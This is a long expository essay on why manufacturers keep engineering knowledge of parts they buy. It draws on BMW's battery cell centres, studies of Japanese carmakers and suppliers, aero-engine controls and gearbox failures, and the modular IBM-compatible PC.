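# Why firms keep knowledge of systems they no longer produce themselves

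## Making a part and understanding it are separate decisions

Manufacturers of complicated products buy many of their parts from other firms. A typical passenger car has more than 30,000 components, and suppliers make a large share of them and often design them too. Some manufacturers still pay engineers to understand parts that the firm has stopped making or never made. Since the 1990s, management researchers have debated whether this is worth the money and how much a firm needs to know about what it buys.

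BMW buys the battery cells for its electric cars but also develops cells itself. Cells store the car's energy and strongly affect its range and charging speed. In November 2026 BMW Group named Samsung SDI in Europe and LG Energy Solution in the United States as additional suppliers, alongside CATL and EVE Energy. BMW's own plants assemble the bought cells into battery packs. Its engineers also develop cells and build prototypes at a laboratory in Munich, and they work out how to manufacture cells at a pilot plant in nearby Parsdorf, whose output doesn't go into series-production cars.

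Engineers in Munich write the "recipe" for the cell's chemistry, their colleagues in Parsdorf test whether a factory could produce it, and suppliers then make it at scale. Milan Nedeljković, who ran production on BMW's board when Parsdorf opened, described this sequence, according to Automotive Logistics' *BMW battery cell centre integrates engineering, purchasing and production*. A supplier with the right chemistry can still make a bad cell, and Markus Fallböhmer, BMW's head of battery production, thinks handing over a recipe is not enough. He counts more than 3,000 interdependencies in producing and supplying batteries.

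BMW has left open whether it might one day make cells in volume. In BMW Group's *How the battery cell of the future is taking shape* (2019), the company said the decision depends on the supplier market, and that it sees no serious dependency while enough cell makers compete worldwide. All of this is BMW's own account of its strategy, so it is good evidence of what the company pays for but weak evidence that the knowledge is worth the money. BMW's move to cylindrical cells for its sixth generation of batteries does suggest that it is, because some of its suppliers, including Northvolt, were not making cells of that shape at the time. A buyer limited to its suppliers' catalogues would have had trouble making that change.

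### The two boundaries, and two kinds of knowledge

BMW makes its own battery packs but buys the cells, so its production boundary, the line between what a firm makes and what it buys, runs between the two. Its knowledge boundary, the line between what a firm understands well enough to specify, judge or improve and what it does not, lies further out, somewhere inside cell manufacturing. *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001) argues that firms have to set these boundaries separately, because "make or buy" is a different question for a product than for the technology underneath it.

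The paper focuses on the systems integrator, a firm that designs a product as a whole and coordinates the suppliers who design or make its parts. A carmaker is the usual example. Brusoni and Prencipe also define a systems integrator as having wide technical knowledge, which comes close to settling by definition how much such a firm must know. The definition without that requirement leaves the question open.

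A firm can have two kinds of knowledge about a part it buys, component knowledge and architectural knowledge. Most later work relies on this distinction, which Henderson and Clark (1990) drew in *Architectural Innovation* and explained with a room fan. The fan has a blade, a motor, a guard, a control system and a housing. Component knowledge covers the idea behind each part (an electric motor will turn the blade) and the way a particular motor carries out that idea. Architectural knowledge covers how the parts fit and act together. A company that makes large ceiling fans and decides to make a portable one already understands blades and motors. It does not yet know how motor size, blade size and airflow trade off when the fan has to be small, or how the weight of the housing affects the blade.

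Henderson and Clark argued that the second kind of knowledge is easy to overlook because, once an industry settles on a standard design, engineers stop asking how the parts should fit together. The answer becomes part of the firm's routines and of who usually talks to whom. Xerox had invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier. In the mid-1970s, competitors brought out small copiers that needed little new science, but Xerox took almost eight years to answer with a competitive machine and lost half its market share in that time.

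Henderson and Clark were writing about products that a single organization designs and manufactures. When several firms each make part of a product, it is not obvious which of them will hold the architectural knowledge. Mari Sako and Fiona Murray, whom Brusoni and Prencipe quote, gave the example of noise and vibration in a car, which depend on the body, chassis, engine and drive-train together. Even if each supplier knows its own system thoroughly, the assembled car may not work.

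In *Knowledge Partitioning in the Inter-Firm Division of Labor*, a study of Japanese carmakers and their suppliers, Takeishi (1999) applied the distinction to buyers. He defined component knowledge to include a part's technology, its cost and the process for making it. This broader definition is sensible because a buyer has to negotiate a price as well as read a drawing.

Most of the parts in that study were black-box parts, which the supplier designs in detail to meet the buyer's requirements. For a brake, the carmaker might set the stopping performance, the space available and the target cost, and the supplier's engineers would work out the rest. The practice was common in Japan by then. In a March 1999 survey of suppliers that Takeishi ran with two colleagues, 128 of 151 responses concerned black-box parts. Only 16 concerned parts that the carmaker had designed in detail, and 6 concerned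 parts that the supplier had developed alone. BMW's cells, if the company describes them correctly, are closer to the parts designed by carmakers, because BMW develops much of the design and the supplier builds to it.

How much the buyer needs to know about the inside of a part presumably depends on how much the part affects its neighbours. Ulrich (1995), in *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, gave the standard terms for this, modular and integral, and illustrated them with two designs for a small cargo trailer. In the modular trailer each part does one job: the box keeps the weather out, the bed carries the load, the springs suspend it, and the hitch connects it to the car. The integral trailer is a shell in two halves with slots cut into them, and the strips of material between the slots act as the springs. The upper half therefore both protects the cargo and helps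 to suspend it, so an engineer who changes it for one purpose also affects the other.

Ulrich's definition of a modular product requires de-coupled interfaces as well as one job per part, so that a useful change to one part does not force a change in the next. Suppose the trailer's box grips the edge of the bed in a slot of fixed height. If the engineers thicken the bed to carry heavier loads, they must redesign the box too, so the two parts are coupled even though each does a single job. Ulrich called these types idealized, and most real products mix them. In a car, for example, the radio is close to a pure module, but no single part provides a quiet ride.

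### Dividing the work and dividing the knowledge

When a carmaker hands the design of a brake to a supplier, it divides a task. Eric von Hippel, an economist of innovation, called this task partitioning and studied how it affects the cost of solving problems that span two groups. Takeishi added that firms also divide knowledge, and need not divide it the same way they divide tasks. The carmaker can outsource the design work and keep people who could have done it, or keep neither.

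Firms differ in how much they know about the parts they buy. A 1995 survey by Jeffrey Liker and colleagues, which Takeishi cites, asked suppliers of subsystems about their customers. About 22 percent of the American suppliers complained that the customer lacked technical knowledge, compared with about 9 percent of the Japanese suppliers and about 5 percent of Toyota's. The comparison is rough because suppliers in different countries may complain at different rates. Takeishi's own data are cleaner because he compared carmakers that bought from the same supplier. He still found that some knew more than others, and that those who knew more tended to get better-designed parts.

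A firm that decides to buy a part can still choose to keep its knowledge of it, but buying makes that harder. Engineers learn much of what they know by doing the work, and they lose that practice when the firm stops designing the part. An engineer at one carmaker told Takeishi that the results were very good for a few years after suppliers took over the design of some components. Then the carmaker's own engineers began to forget what they had known, and the designs stopped improving as expected. On this account, a firm that buys a part without deciding whether to keep its knowledge will gradually lose it, and will notice only some years later.

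### Why design moved to suppliers, and what it costs to keep the engineers

Firms had good reasons to hand over design. In 1991 Kim Clark and Takahiro Fujimoto showed that the black-box system had helped Japanese carmakers develop new models faster and with fewer engineering hours, and American and European carmakers then adopted something similar. Firms in many industries also wanted to share fixed costs, gain flexibility and use specialists' expertise, and pressure to downsize in the 1990s gave them another reason to outsource. Takeishi cites a 1998 survey in which leading Western companies were doing about 80 percent of their engineering tasks themselves and planned to outsource about half of them by 2000.

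Keeping people who understand the outsourced work uses up some of that saving. For one part, BMW invested 200 million euros in its Munich centre, which opened in 2019, and planned up to 200 jobs there. BMW Group's *Expertise built into every cell* gave about 80 employees and a total investment of around 170 million euros for Parsdorf, with support from the German and Bavarian governments. Together, the two centres account for about 370 million euros and at most about 280 jobs. BMW had 154,540 employees at the end of 2025 and earned 10.2 billion euros before tax that year, so the centres would employ fewer than one in 500 of its staff, and the investment is under 4 percent of one year's pre-tax profit. Salaries and running costs are extra.

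A pilot plant looks cheap for the part that decides an electric car's range. But no carmaker could run one for each of 30,000 components, so the firm has to choose which parts to understand and how well. The money is also easiest to cut in a bad year, because suppliers keep delivering and nothing breaks right away.

### The principal's problem

In economics, a principal is anyone who delegates work to someone else and bears the consequences. What the principal still knows about that work is its retained understanding, which it needs for three jobs.

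A firm that buys a part still has to specify the work. Oliver Zipse, BMW's chairman when its battery cell centre in Munich opened in 2019, claimed in BMW Group's *From material selection to prototype construction* that the company could specify the exact cell formats it wanted to buy, along with the materials and conditions.

A firm that outsources a part still has to check what the supplier delivers. A supplier's sales manager told Takeishi about a carmaker that had given its suppliers more of the design work but could not evaluate their newest technology. The manager said this carmaker was always behind its leading rivals in adopting new components.

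The firm also has to get mistakes corrected, which may be the hardest of the three tasks when no single supplier is at fault. If a finished car vibrates at high speed, the makers of the engine, the chassis and the body can each truthfully show that their part meets its specification. Someone must know enough to say which part should change, and the suppliers must believe that person. Brusoni and Prencipe thought that suppliers accept an integrator's direction largely because the integrator knows more about the whole system than any of them does. They reported that integrators that had cut too many staff could no longer define the problem they wanted solved, and that suppliers then stopped assuming these integrators were competent.

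A principal that keeps too little understanding can't do these jobs, and one that keeps too much pays twice for the same expertise. There are four main answers to how much is enough. Brusoni, Prencipe and Keith Pavitt argue in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (2001) that a firm should know more than it makes, because the technologies in a product advance at uneven speeds and its parts affect one another in ways that nobody can fully predict. Ron Sanchez and Joseph Mahoney hold that a firm needs to know only the interfaces, since once it has completely specified how the parts connect, it can leave their insides to the suppliers. Charles Fine and Daniel Whitney think a firm can pay others to do what it knows how to do, but shouldn't rely on them for what it doesn't. The fourth answer is that a firm should keep doing some of the work, because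 engineers who no longer design or make anything of the kind gradually lose the ability to judge it.

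## The view that a systems integrator must know more than it makes: aero-engines

Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt developed their argument by studying the jet engine's control system. They concluded that what they called multitechnology firms, whose products draw on many separate bodies of engineering knowledge, need knowledge "in excess of what they need for what they make".

One reason is that the technologies in a product improve at uneven rates. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg observed that when some parts of a product improve faster than others, engineers turn to the parts holding them back. Brusoni and Prencipe illustrated this with the laptop of 2001, whose processor had enough power to send a crewed shuttle to the moon but whose battery barely lasted a flight across the Atlantic. A laptop maker that buys both parts has to decide whether to wait for better batteries or ask for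 a processor that draws less current, because neither supplier is well placed to make that choice. To decide, it needs some idea of where battery chemistry and chip design are heading, even though it makes neither batteries nor chips.

The other reason is that engineers can't fully predict how parts will interact, so when they change one part they have to check several others. A buyer that knows only what each part is supposed to do will find out about a bad interaction late, perhaps from its customers.

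Brusoni and Prencipe argued that firms keep such knowledge mostly because they may not have time to acquire it when a problem comes up. They thought a firm has time to pay a consultant, buy a licence or buy the part if the technology is stable and the parts are modular, but not if the technology moves quickly or the parts interact unexpectedly. In those cases it must already have the knowledge. A firm that has it can direct a network of specialist suppliers without owning them.

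### What an engine control does

When a pilot moves a lever to request thrust, the engine control calculates the fuel needed, feeds it to the combustion chamber, and holds the engine at the right power as altitude, temperature and airspeed change. It must also keep the engine from overheating. In *Anticipated joint venture between Goodrich Corporation and Rolls-Royce plc* (2009), the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then a British competition authority, put controls at 15 to 30 percent of the cost of an engine.

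Until the 1970s most engine controls were hydromechanical, meaning that they calculated with gears, springs, bellows, cams and fuel pressure. *Aircraft turbine engine control systems development* (Lutambo, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes how a spinning governor measured the engine's speed and a three-dimensional cam with a notched surface held the schedule of fuel flows. The schedule was hard to fine-tune because it was cut into metal. Each control also fitted only one engine, so redesigning the engine meant redesigning the control. By the 1970s engineers had learned how the engine and its control affected each other and could describe the interface between them well. Control technology was also changing slowly.

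Engines then grew larger, and the new designs had a high bypass ratio, meaning that much more air flowed around the hot core than through it. Their thrust was harder to calculate, and pilots had to adjust the throttle more often to avoid overheating the engine or exceeding its rated power. Cams and springs couldn't calculate quickly or accurately enough, and most of the measurements were available in electronic form anyway. Between 1981 and 1983, NASA and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney tested a digital control with full authority over many functions of the F100, a military engine.

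A full-authority digital engine control, or FADEC, consists of a computer and its sensors and actuators. It receives the lever position, air density, and engine temperatures and pressures up to 70 times a second, and uses them to set the fuel flow and the positions of vanes and valves inside the engine. The pilot has no manual override. If the whole system fails, the engine stops, so manufacturers build in two or more identical channels.

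Digital controls took over jobs that pilots had done and affected more of the engine than the old controls had. This did not make the engine less modular, because software now managed the links between the control and the rest of the engine, and engineers could reuse the same hardware and software modules on different engines. The control's technology now changed quickly, but its connections to the engine had become fairly predictable. Lutambo and colleagues describe this change in nearly the same words Prencipe had used a decade earlier, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

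### Who made the controls, and what the engine makers kept

General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce dominate the market for large commercial engines. Prencipe (2004), in *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities*, studied their dealings with control suppliers during the switch to digital controls, drawing heavily on his joint work with Brusoni and Pavitt. He anonymised the firms as Companies A, B and C. His evidence came from a four-year field study with 27 interviews, along with trade journals, company reports and US patents from 1977 to 1996.

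Company A made its own hydromechanical controls, outsourced them as the technology matured, and then brought digital components in house when they appeared in the 1980s. In 1996 it sold the digital components business and began buying from it. It kept the people who designed the control's overall architecture, fitted the components into the engine and followed developments in digital electronics. Company B relied on a supplier within its own group throughout.

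Company C, which always bought its engine controls from independent suppliers, is the most useful case for the argument. It knew little about digital electronics when they arrived, so it was slower than the other two companies to see the change coming and then had trouble fitting the new controls to its engines. Rather than buy a supplier, it invested in its own understanding of digital electronics, and in 1990 it set up long-term research partnerships with selected university departments. Prencipe reports that it eventually caught up.

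Patent data support the same conclusion. Prencipe used an index called revealed technological advantage, which is a firm's share of the industry's patents in one field divided by its share of the industry's patents in all fields. A firm with 20 percent of all the patents and 30 percent of those on controls has an index of 1.5 for controls. An index above 1 means that the firm patents more in that field than its overall share would suggest.

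| | Controls, 1977–86 | Controls, 1987–96 | Gearboxes, 1977–86 | Gearboxes, 1987–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1.10 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Company B | 1.10 | 1.31 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| Company C | 0.62 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 0.96 |

Company C's index for controls rose from 0.62 to 1.08 although it did not produce controls. The head of engine controls at one of the large engine makers sorted the control patents by what their abstracts described. Company C had the most patents on how the components fit together, but it also held patents on the physical make-up of the units and especially on how they behave. The index measures where a firm concentrates its effort, not how much it knows in total, so a large company with an index of 0.84 may hold more control patents than a smaller one with 1.08.

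Prencipe's earlier article on the same controls, *Breadth and Depth of Technological Capabilities in Complex Product Systems* (2000), distinguishes between the breadth and depth of the knowledge a firm might keep. Breadth is the range of technologies the firm understands, which the engine makers widened when controls went digital. Depth is how well it understands the inner workings of a component. Prencipe found that engine makers' knowledge went beyond the architecture of the control, and he argued that they needed to understand how components worked inside to specify them, test them and fit them into the engine.

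The phrase "knows more than it makes" fits Company C's engine-control hardware well but its software less well. Its engineers might specify the hardware and leave suppliers to design and make it. They also only specified the interface software, which checks signals, detects faults and exchanges data with the aircraft. But they designed and wrote the core software, which governs the engine itself and matters most to its performance.

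The firm's involvement also varied from one engine to the next. On some programmes it did little more than define requirements, to save money. On later ones it sometimes did most of the development work to avoid losing the ability to do it. Managers there seem to have thought that understanding fades without practice, which counts against the view that knowing and making are fully separable.

### The gearbox failures

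Specialists such as Fiat Avio designed and made the gearboxes mounted on the outside of aircraft engines, and some invested in new engine programmes in return for a share of the revenue. Prencipe calls this a modular division of labour. It worked because gearboxes rely on lubrication and fluid mechanics, which had been stable for two decades, and because their interface with the engine was well understood. It stopped working in the 1990s, when the engine makers launched much more powerful engines for the Boeing 777.

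Company A developed its new gearbox with a long-standing supplier that had bought a stake in the programme, and the two firms' teams worked in the same place. Company C used an ordinary contract. Both had trouble in 1997. That spring, bearings on one engine seized for lack of lubrication, and Cathay Pacific and Dragonair had to ground their Airbus A330s. In March, an airline suspended transatlantic flights after detectors found metal debris from gearbox bearings on another engine. Company B, whose gearbox came from a sister company, had no such problems.

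Prencipe blames the size of the engines, which were so much larger than earlier ones that parts no longer fitted together predictably. Neither the engine makers nor the suppliers knew enough about the other's work to foresee this. Companies A and C had reduced their involvement in gearboxes, partly to save money, and had not invested in keeping their knowledge of them. The technical director of Company C told him: "We kept outsourcing gearboxes, and we have lost the ability to integrate them!"

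That admission is the best evidence in the study, because it comes from someone who had good reason to blame the supplier. The patent evidence on gearboxes is much weaker. Prencipe reads it as showing that Companies A and C had let their knowledge decline, but Company A's gearbox index rose from 0.84 to 0.94, and in the later period the three firms were within 0.09 of each other. His interviews on gearboxes covered only one engine maker and two suppliers, so most of what he says about the other two engine makers rests on published sources and patents.

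The comparison also lacks a firm that bought its gearbox from outside while keeping a strong understanding of it. The firm that did well had a gearbox maker in its corporate group. The case is good evidence that ignorance of a bought part is dangerous, even when the part is mature and the supplier is a close partner. Only Company C's experience with controls suggests that understanding a part without fully producing it is enough.

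### How much capability to keep, and what it is for

Between making a part and knowing nothing about it there are several places to stop. Building on Prencipe's *Technological Competencies and Product's Evolutionary Dynamics* (1997), a case study of the aero-engine industry, Ove Granstrand, Pari Patel and Keith Pavitt set out four intermediate positions for a firm that outsources a part. In rising order, with a rough gloss on each, they are:

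- exploratory research, enough to follow the science and notice when something new appears
- applied research, enough to work on how the technology might serve the firm's products
- systems integration, enough to specify the part, test it and fit it into the whole
- full design, where the firm could hand a supplier finished drawings and buy only the manufacturing

On this scale, Company A's controls after 1996 are at the level of systems integration. Company C's are at about the same level for hardware and one step higher for the core software. Granstrand and his colleagues thought firms should never drop below research capability in any part, however many suppliers offer it, because otherwise they can't monitor what suppliers bring them. That is a strong claim for a firm with thousands of parts, and the aero-engine cases can't really support it because they cover two large and critical subsystems.

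Prencipe also distinguished two tasks of integration that the retained knowledge serves. Synchronic integration means making today's design work. The firm sets the concept, divides it into subsystems, gives these to suppliers and puts the results together. It also adapts the same architecture for different customers. Diachronic integration means preparing the next design. The firm has to judge which technologies are about to matter, coordinate change among fields that advance at different speeds, and sometimes commit to a new architecture before anyone knows whether it will work.

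In the 1960s Rolls-Royce began investing in engines with three shafts, while its competitors used two. Lazonick and Prencipe (2002), in *Corporate Governance, Innovation, and Competitive Performance in the Commercial Turbofan Industry*, stress that nobody could then be sure the design would prove better. The cost of developing the first one, the RB211, bankrupted the company in 1971. Rolls-Royce survived under state ownership and spent the following decades developing the same architecture into the Trent family, including versions for the Airbus A340 and A380, without paying for a new design each time.

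A firm that only needs to make its current design work can presumably manage with less knowledge of its components. But the gearbox makers' customers failed at this when they stretched an existing design further than before. Company C's trouble with digital controls was instead a failure to prepare for the next design.

### Loose coupling and the two-by-two model

Brusoni and Prencipe generalized from these cases using an idea from the organization theorists Douglas Orton and Karl Weick, which describes how the members of a network relate by their distinctiveness and responsiveness. In Brusoni and Prencipe's version, distinctiveness is how far members master different technical disciplines, and responsiveness is how well they understand and manage the connections between them. Firms that trade at arm's length are distinctive but not responsive, which Orton and Weick called a decoupled system.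 The departments of a tightly run company are responsive but may lose their distinctiveness, which is tight coupling. In a loosely coupled system, members are both distinctive and responsive.

Brusoni and Prencipe used "loose coupling" to describe a relationship in which, for example, a brake supplier can pursue its own research as freely as any independent firm and still change course when the carmaker needs it to. They thought only a systems integrator with wide knowledge had the authority to make this happen. They wanted to correct the common use of the term to mean something halfway between a market and a hierarchy.

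In their model, the kind of coupling a product needs depends on how predictably its parts interact and how fast the component technologies change.

| | Predictable interactions | Unpredictable interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow change** | Personal computers: decoupled, firms buy parts on the market | Cars: loosely coupled, a carmaker leads its suppliers |
| **Fast change** | Pharmaceuticals: loosely coupled, a large drug firm leads smaller ones | Mobile phone systems: tightly coupled, one firm does most of the work |

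A PC assembler can mix and match parts because standard interfaces make them fit. Brusoni and Prencipe say this kind of network has no systems integrator. Makers of mobile phone systems faced the opposite conditions, and the vertically integrated firms among them did well because a single management could set the rules for everything and sell customers a complete system.

The car is in the loosely coupled group because its basic design is stable but its noise and vibration remain hard to predict. Suppliers improve their own components within a family of cars, and the carmaker reorganizes the network around each new family it develops. In pharmaceuticals the science moves quickly. Small biotechnology firms each pursue a specific hypothesis, and large drug companies lead the research networks that connect them. Brusoni and Prencipe expected the large firm to end unpromising lines of research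 once good candidates emerged, but acknowledged that the data they used did not show precisely what happens at that stage.

So the claim that a firm must know more than it makes applies to only two of the four cells, which makes it more plausible than it would be as a general rule. In a decoupled network the assembler needs little knowledge of the parts, and in a tightly coupled one the firm makes most of what it knows about.

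The model has some unresolved problems. The article classes the personal computer as a product with slow-changing technology, yet uses the laptop's processor as its example of sweeping change. The argument is about uneven rates of change among a product's technologies, but the table sorts products by whether change is fast or slow, and a product's technologies could in principle all change quickly together. Brusoni and Prencipe also say little about why the interactions in drug discovery should count as predictable.

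The gearbox raises a more practical difficulty. Before 1997 engineers would have classed it with the personal computer, as a mature part with a well-understood interface, but its interactions turned out to be unpredictable, like those in a car. A manager who uses the model has to know in advance whether a part's interactions are predictable, and this is hard to judge if the firm has given up its knowledge of the part.

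### Mukai's objection, and how much of the argument survives

Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital*, found that the history of engine controls did not fit the account of Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), who treated the early 1980s as the point when digital control arrived and relations between engine makers and control suppliers loosened. Mukai agrees that the number of variables a control regulated rose sharply with FADEC. But electronics had been gradually added to controls for years, during the period that the 2001 article labels hydromechanical. Some of these systems were analog, and others were supervisory, meaning that electronics adjusted a hydromechanical control that remained the primary one.

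Other evidence supports Mukai on this. The Rolls-Royce Proteus, a turboprop that entered service in 1957, already had a full-authority electronic control, though an analog one. *Propulsion controls*, a NASA paper written while the change was under way, predicted an orderly transition from electronic trimming of hydromechanical controls to full digital authority, which suggests that the industry did not expect a sudden break.

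Mukai also notes that engines improved greatly in the 1960s and 1970s, with higher bypass ratios, pressures and temperatures. They hardly changed in the 1980s, when controls were advancing, and then improved again in the 1990s. Lazonick and Prencipe's own account is at least partly consistent with this, since they date a dramatic gain in propulsive efficiency to the high-bypass engines of the 1970s. Mukai argues that if engines and controls always advanced by turns, neither the relative pace of the two technologies nor the predictability of their interactions can explain why relations loosened when they did.

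This seems right as a criticism of the explanation of timing. The 2001 article can account for the change in organization only if conditions changed around 1980, and a gradual shift with alternating advances doesn't provide such a change.

It does less damage to the general claim. When two technologies take turns advancing, each advance creates the kind of imbalance that Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt had in mind. The high-bypass engines of the 1970s needed calculations that hydromechanical controls couldn't perform, so engineers moved to digital ones. An engine maker that understood only engines would have been slow to see that digital controls were the answer, as Company C was.

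Mukai's history does weaken the argument about time. If electronics came in over two or three decades, a firm that had neglected the subject could still learn it, as Company C did. Prencipe reports delay and integration problems but quantifies neither. Control technology also did not keep advancing rapidly after the switch. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Distributed Control for Turbine Propulsion* (2019), modern FADECs still used technology from the early 1980s. Ignorance of controls did harm a firm, but the firm could recover. Ignorance of gearboxes did its harm faster, because nobody noticed the problem until aircraft were in service. The aero-engine evidence therefore supports unpredictable interactions more strongly than uneven rates of change as a reason for excess knowledge.

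None of these studies compares the cost of keeping the knowledge with the cost of the failures, and three companies are too few to show how much a firm needs to know. The industry's later history doesn't show this either. According to the OFT, in 2008 Pratt & Whitney bought controls from a sister company, while General Electric relied on outside suppliers such as BAE Systems for electronic controls. General Electric was the market leader, so an engine maker can evidently lead the industry without its own controls factory.

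Rolls-Royce moved the other way. It bought most of its controls from Goodrich, an American supplier, and in December 2008 the two companies announced a joint venture, to which Goodrich would transfer about 1,100 people and Rolls-Royce about 180. The OFT noted that Rolls-Royce was contributing mainly engineers, with no particular revenue attached to their work. In June 2012 Rolls-Royce agreed to buy Goodrich's half, calling engine controls a critical capability (Rolls-Royce, 2012).

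This could mean that understanding controls without making them had not been enough. But United Technologies, the parent of Pratt & Whitney, was buying Goodrich at the time, so without the purchase Rolls-Royce would have shared its controls business with a rival. The engineers Rolls-Royce had kept probably helped make the purchase practical, since without people who understood controls it would have had trouble judging what it was buying.

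## The view that standard interfaces let a firm drop component knowledge

Several researchers concluded that well-designed connections between parts can replace much of the knowledge that Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt wanted firms to keep. A firm that assembles personal computers buys most of its parts from catalogues, from makers whose work it barely understands, and the computers still work. Rolls-Royce could not have bought an engine control from a catalogue and fitted it to any engine.

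Sanchez and Mahoney (1996), in *Modularity, flexibility, and knowledge management in product and organization design*, built on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of nearly decomposable systems, in which the elements inside each part affect one another strongly but the parts affect one another only weakly. A firm that designs a product this way first settles the connections between the parts and forbids changes to them for a set period. Separate teams or companies can then develop the parts at the same time, because each knows what its part must connect to. Sanchez and Mahoney called this embedded coordination, and thought it coordinated development as a hierarchy would, "without the need to continually exercise authority".

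They also used the term loose coupling, but they thought the interfaces held the network together, whereas Brusoni and Prencipe thought a knowledgeable firm did. They believed a firm still had to learn, but that it should separate what it learns about the architecture from what it learns about components, and deliberately manage the link between the two. In *The Economics of System Integration*, Dosi, Hobday and colleagues (2002) described what this implies for the firm's boundaries. On this view, a company can specialize in designing or assembling the final product, or in a single module, and deal with the others through the market.

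### How a fixed interface does the work of shared knowledge

Suppose a computer company and a disk drive maker have no agreed interface. A drive engineer who wants a stronger motor has to find out whether the computer's power supply can run it, whether the extra heat will disturb nearby chips, and whether the software allows enough time for the motor to get up to speed. Someone has to understand both products to answer these questions.

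An interface specification sets the drive's size, connector and maximum current in advance, along with the temperatures it must tolerate, the longest delay allowed and the commands it must carry out. It has to cover every way the two products affect each other, so a standard plug is only a small part of it.

The drive maker may then change anything the specification leaves open, such as the number of disks, the magnetic coating or the recording heads. The computer company can likewise redesign the rest of the machine, and neither has to explain its reasons to the other. When the agreed period ends, somebody can revise the interface and everyone adjusts at once.

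The supplier tests whether its drives conform to the standard before shipping them, and the buyer can test a sample without knowing how a drive works, by connecting it, sending the commands and checking the replies. All three of the principal's jobs become easier, because the buyer can specify the part by naming the standard, check it by running the test, and correct a fault by ordering from another supplier. Being able to order elsewhere probably does the most to reduce what the buyer needs to know, since a firm that can replace a part doesn't need to find out why it failed.

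### The IBM-compatible personal computer

IBM introduced its Personal Computer in August 1981. A small group had designed it in about a year, largely from parts that any company could buy, including a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. IBM also published a technical manual with the circuit diagrams and the complete code of the BIOS, a small program that lets other software use the hardware. Other firms could therefore design add-on cards and write programs without consulting IBM, and competitors soon sold computers that accepted the same cards and ran the same programs.

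| Interface | What it fixed | What an assembler could afford not to know |
|---|---|---|
| Processor instructions and pins | The instructions that programs may use, and the signal on each pin | How to design or make a processor |
| BIOS calls | Numbered requests, such as "read this part of the disk" | How the operating system works inside |
| Expansion slot | The shape of the slot, its 62 contacts, and their voltages and timing | How to design a display card or a modem |
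| Disk-drive interface (standard from the later 1980s) | The cable and the commands a drive obeys | How a drive records data and finds it again |
| Operating-system calls | The services that a program can request | How anyone writes a spreadsheet |

At first an assembler still needed a good deal of skill. IBM held the copyright in its BIOS, so Compaq's programmers wrote a new one that behaved the same way. From 1984 Phoenix sold a compatible BIOS to other manufacturers, and chip makers began selling small sets of chips that replaced most of the circuits on IBM's main board. After that an assembler needed to know about prices, cooling, power supplies, reliable vendors and its customers' tastes, but not about semiconductor physics or magnetic recording.

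Early on, reviewers and buyers tested a computer's compatibility by running demanding programs on it, especially the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft's Flight Simulator, because nobody certified it. These programs bypassed the BIOS and addressed the hardware directly for speed, so a computer that handled every BIOS call correctly could still fail to run them. The interface that manufacturers had to match therefore included more than the BIOS calls, and they had to discover the rest by testing.

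Langlois and Robertson (1992) distinguished two kinds of network in *Networks and innovation in a modular system*, a study of microcomputers and stereo equipment. In a centralized network, a lead firm sets the standards for its suppliers, as Japanese carmakers do. In a decentralized network, component makers and users settle the standards through the market or by negotiation, and a firm that tries to dictate them risks isolation. Users may ignore even a technically better component if switching to it costs too much.

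IBM's later experience fits this description. It had created the architecture but could no longer change it alone. In 1987 it released computers with a faster expansion bus (the circuit behind the slots), called Micro Channel, and asked other manufacturers to pay for licences. In 1988 Compaq and several allies announced a rival design that still accepted the old cards, and much of the industry kept using the old slot.

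Langlois and Robertson expected a modular system to produce more innovation as well as cheaper parts. A new firm can enter with one good component instead of a whole computer, so many firms try different approaches at once and the industry quickly learns which ones work. Innovations that require changes on both sides of an interface become harder, but firms can still innovate inside a component. Modems from different manufacturers may differ greatly inside as long as they connect to the same system. Langlois and Robertson therefore expected component makers to be more vertically integrated than the firms that sell complete systems. In such an industry, component makers hold the knowledge of how the insides of their parts fit together.

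The many specialized computer firms of the 1980s depended on reusable knowledge as well as on modular design. Ozman (2010), in *The Knowledge Base of Products*, pointed out that knowledge in this industry is easy to reuse, so a specialist can apply one design to many different needs. A part with only one possible customer might not attract any specialists, even if its interface were as clean as those in computers.

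### Buying research and manufacturing in modules

If firms can buy parts from specialists, they might also be able to buy research. Arora, Gambardella and Rullani argued in *Division of Labour and the Locus of Inventive Activity* (1998) that innovation itself could become modular, with each firm concentrating its learning on one module, according to Brusoni and Pavitt's summary in *Problem solving and the co-ordination of innovative activities* (2003). Arora and Gambardella had earlier stressed the growing use of general and abstract knowledge, which computers and simulation software helped to spread. A technician's knowledge of one particular reactor is hard to sell, but once engineers have put the relationships between temperature, pressure and flow into a program, another firm can enter its own figures and get an answer without repeating the experiments.

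The buyer of such a program still needs to know when to doubt it. In the working paper *Authority in the Age of Modularity*, Brusoni (2003) imagined an engineer whose calculations show a process step producing more energy than it consumes. The engineer checks the inputs, then the sensors, and then whether the program was designed for this type of problem. A firm could buy the software and have no one who would notice that the answer was impossible.

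Timothy Sturgeon's *Modular production networks* (2002) argued for this view in manufacturing. Contract manufacturers in electronics take over another firm's product design and do the detailed engineering and production. Because machines now insert the components and firms use the same standard software, the work is much the same for every customer. Sturgeon observed that industries tend to split at points where firms can specify a product very formally. A customer can send files that describe each layer of a circuit board and list every component with its position. The contract manufacturer's staff rely on plenty of unwritten skill, but the customer rarely needs to have it too. Sturgeon found contract manufacturing growing in other industries as well, including clothing, toys, brewing and pharmaceuticals.

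### What the firm saves

A computer assembler can buy processors without running anything like BMW's battery cell centres. How much a firm saves by not keeping such expertise depends on how different the component is from what it already makes. Langlois and Robertson noted that making disk drives and making memory chips may require skills with little in common, and that a firm pays more to take on an activity unlike its existing ones.

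The industry also avoids paying for the same research many times. If each of twenty assemblers kept ten engineers to follow disk drives, two hundred people would be studying work that the drive makers were already doing.

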